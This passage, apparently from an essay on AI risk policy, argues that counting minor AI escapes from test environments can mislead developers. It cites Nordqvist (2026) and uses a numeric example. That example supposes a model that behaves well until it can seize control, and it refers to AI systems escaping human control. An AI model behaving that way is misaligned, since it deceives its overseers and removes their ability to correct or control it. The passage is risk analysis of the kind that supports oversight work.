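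Small failures may reveal little about the causes of a catastrophe. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* that Anthropic's incidents exposed weaknesses in a particular testing setup and did not show that an AI system had escaped all human control. Nordqvist also describes a dilemma from the International AI Safety Report. If developers and governments wait for conclusive proof of danger, safeguards may come too late, but if they act on weak evidence, they may choose restrictions that don't work.

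Fixing the small failures could even lead a developer to compensate too much. Suppose a developer has ten minor escapes a year and a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe. Half of that chance comes from the weaknesses that cause the escapes, and half from a flaw that causes no minor incidents, such as a model's tendency to behave well until it has an opportunity to seize control. If better test environments then prevented 90% of the escapes, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5.5%, but a developer that judged by the number of escapes would think it had fallen to 1%. If it then tripled its use of AI, it would expect a risk of about 3%, but the true risk would be about 16%, higher than the original 10%.
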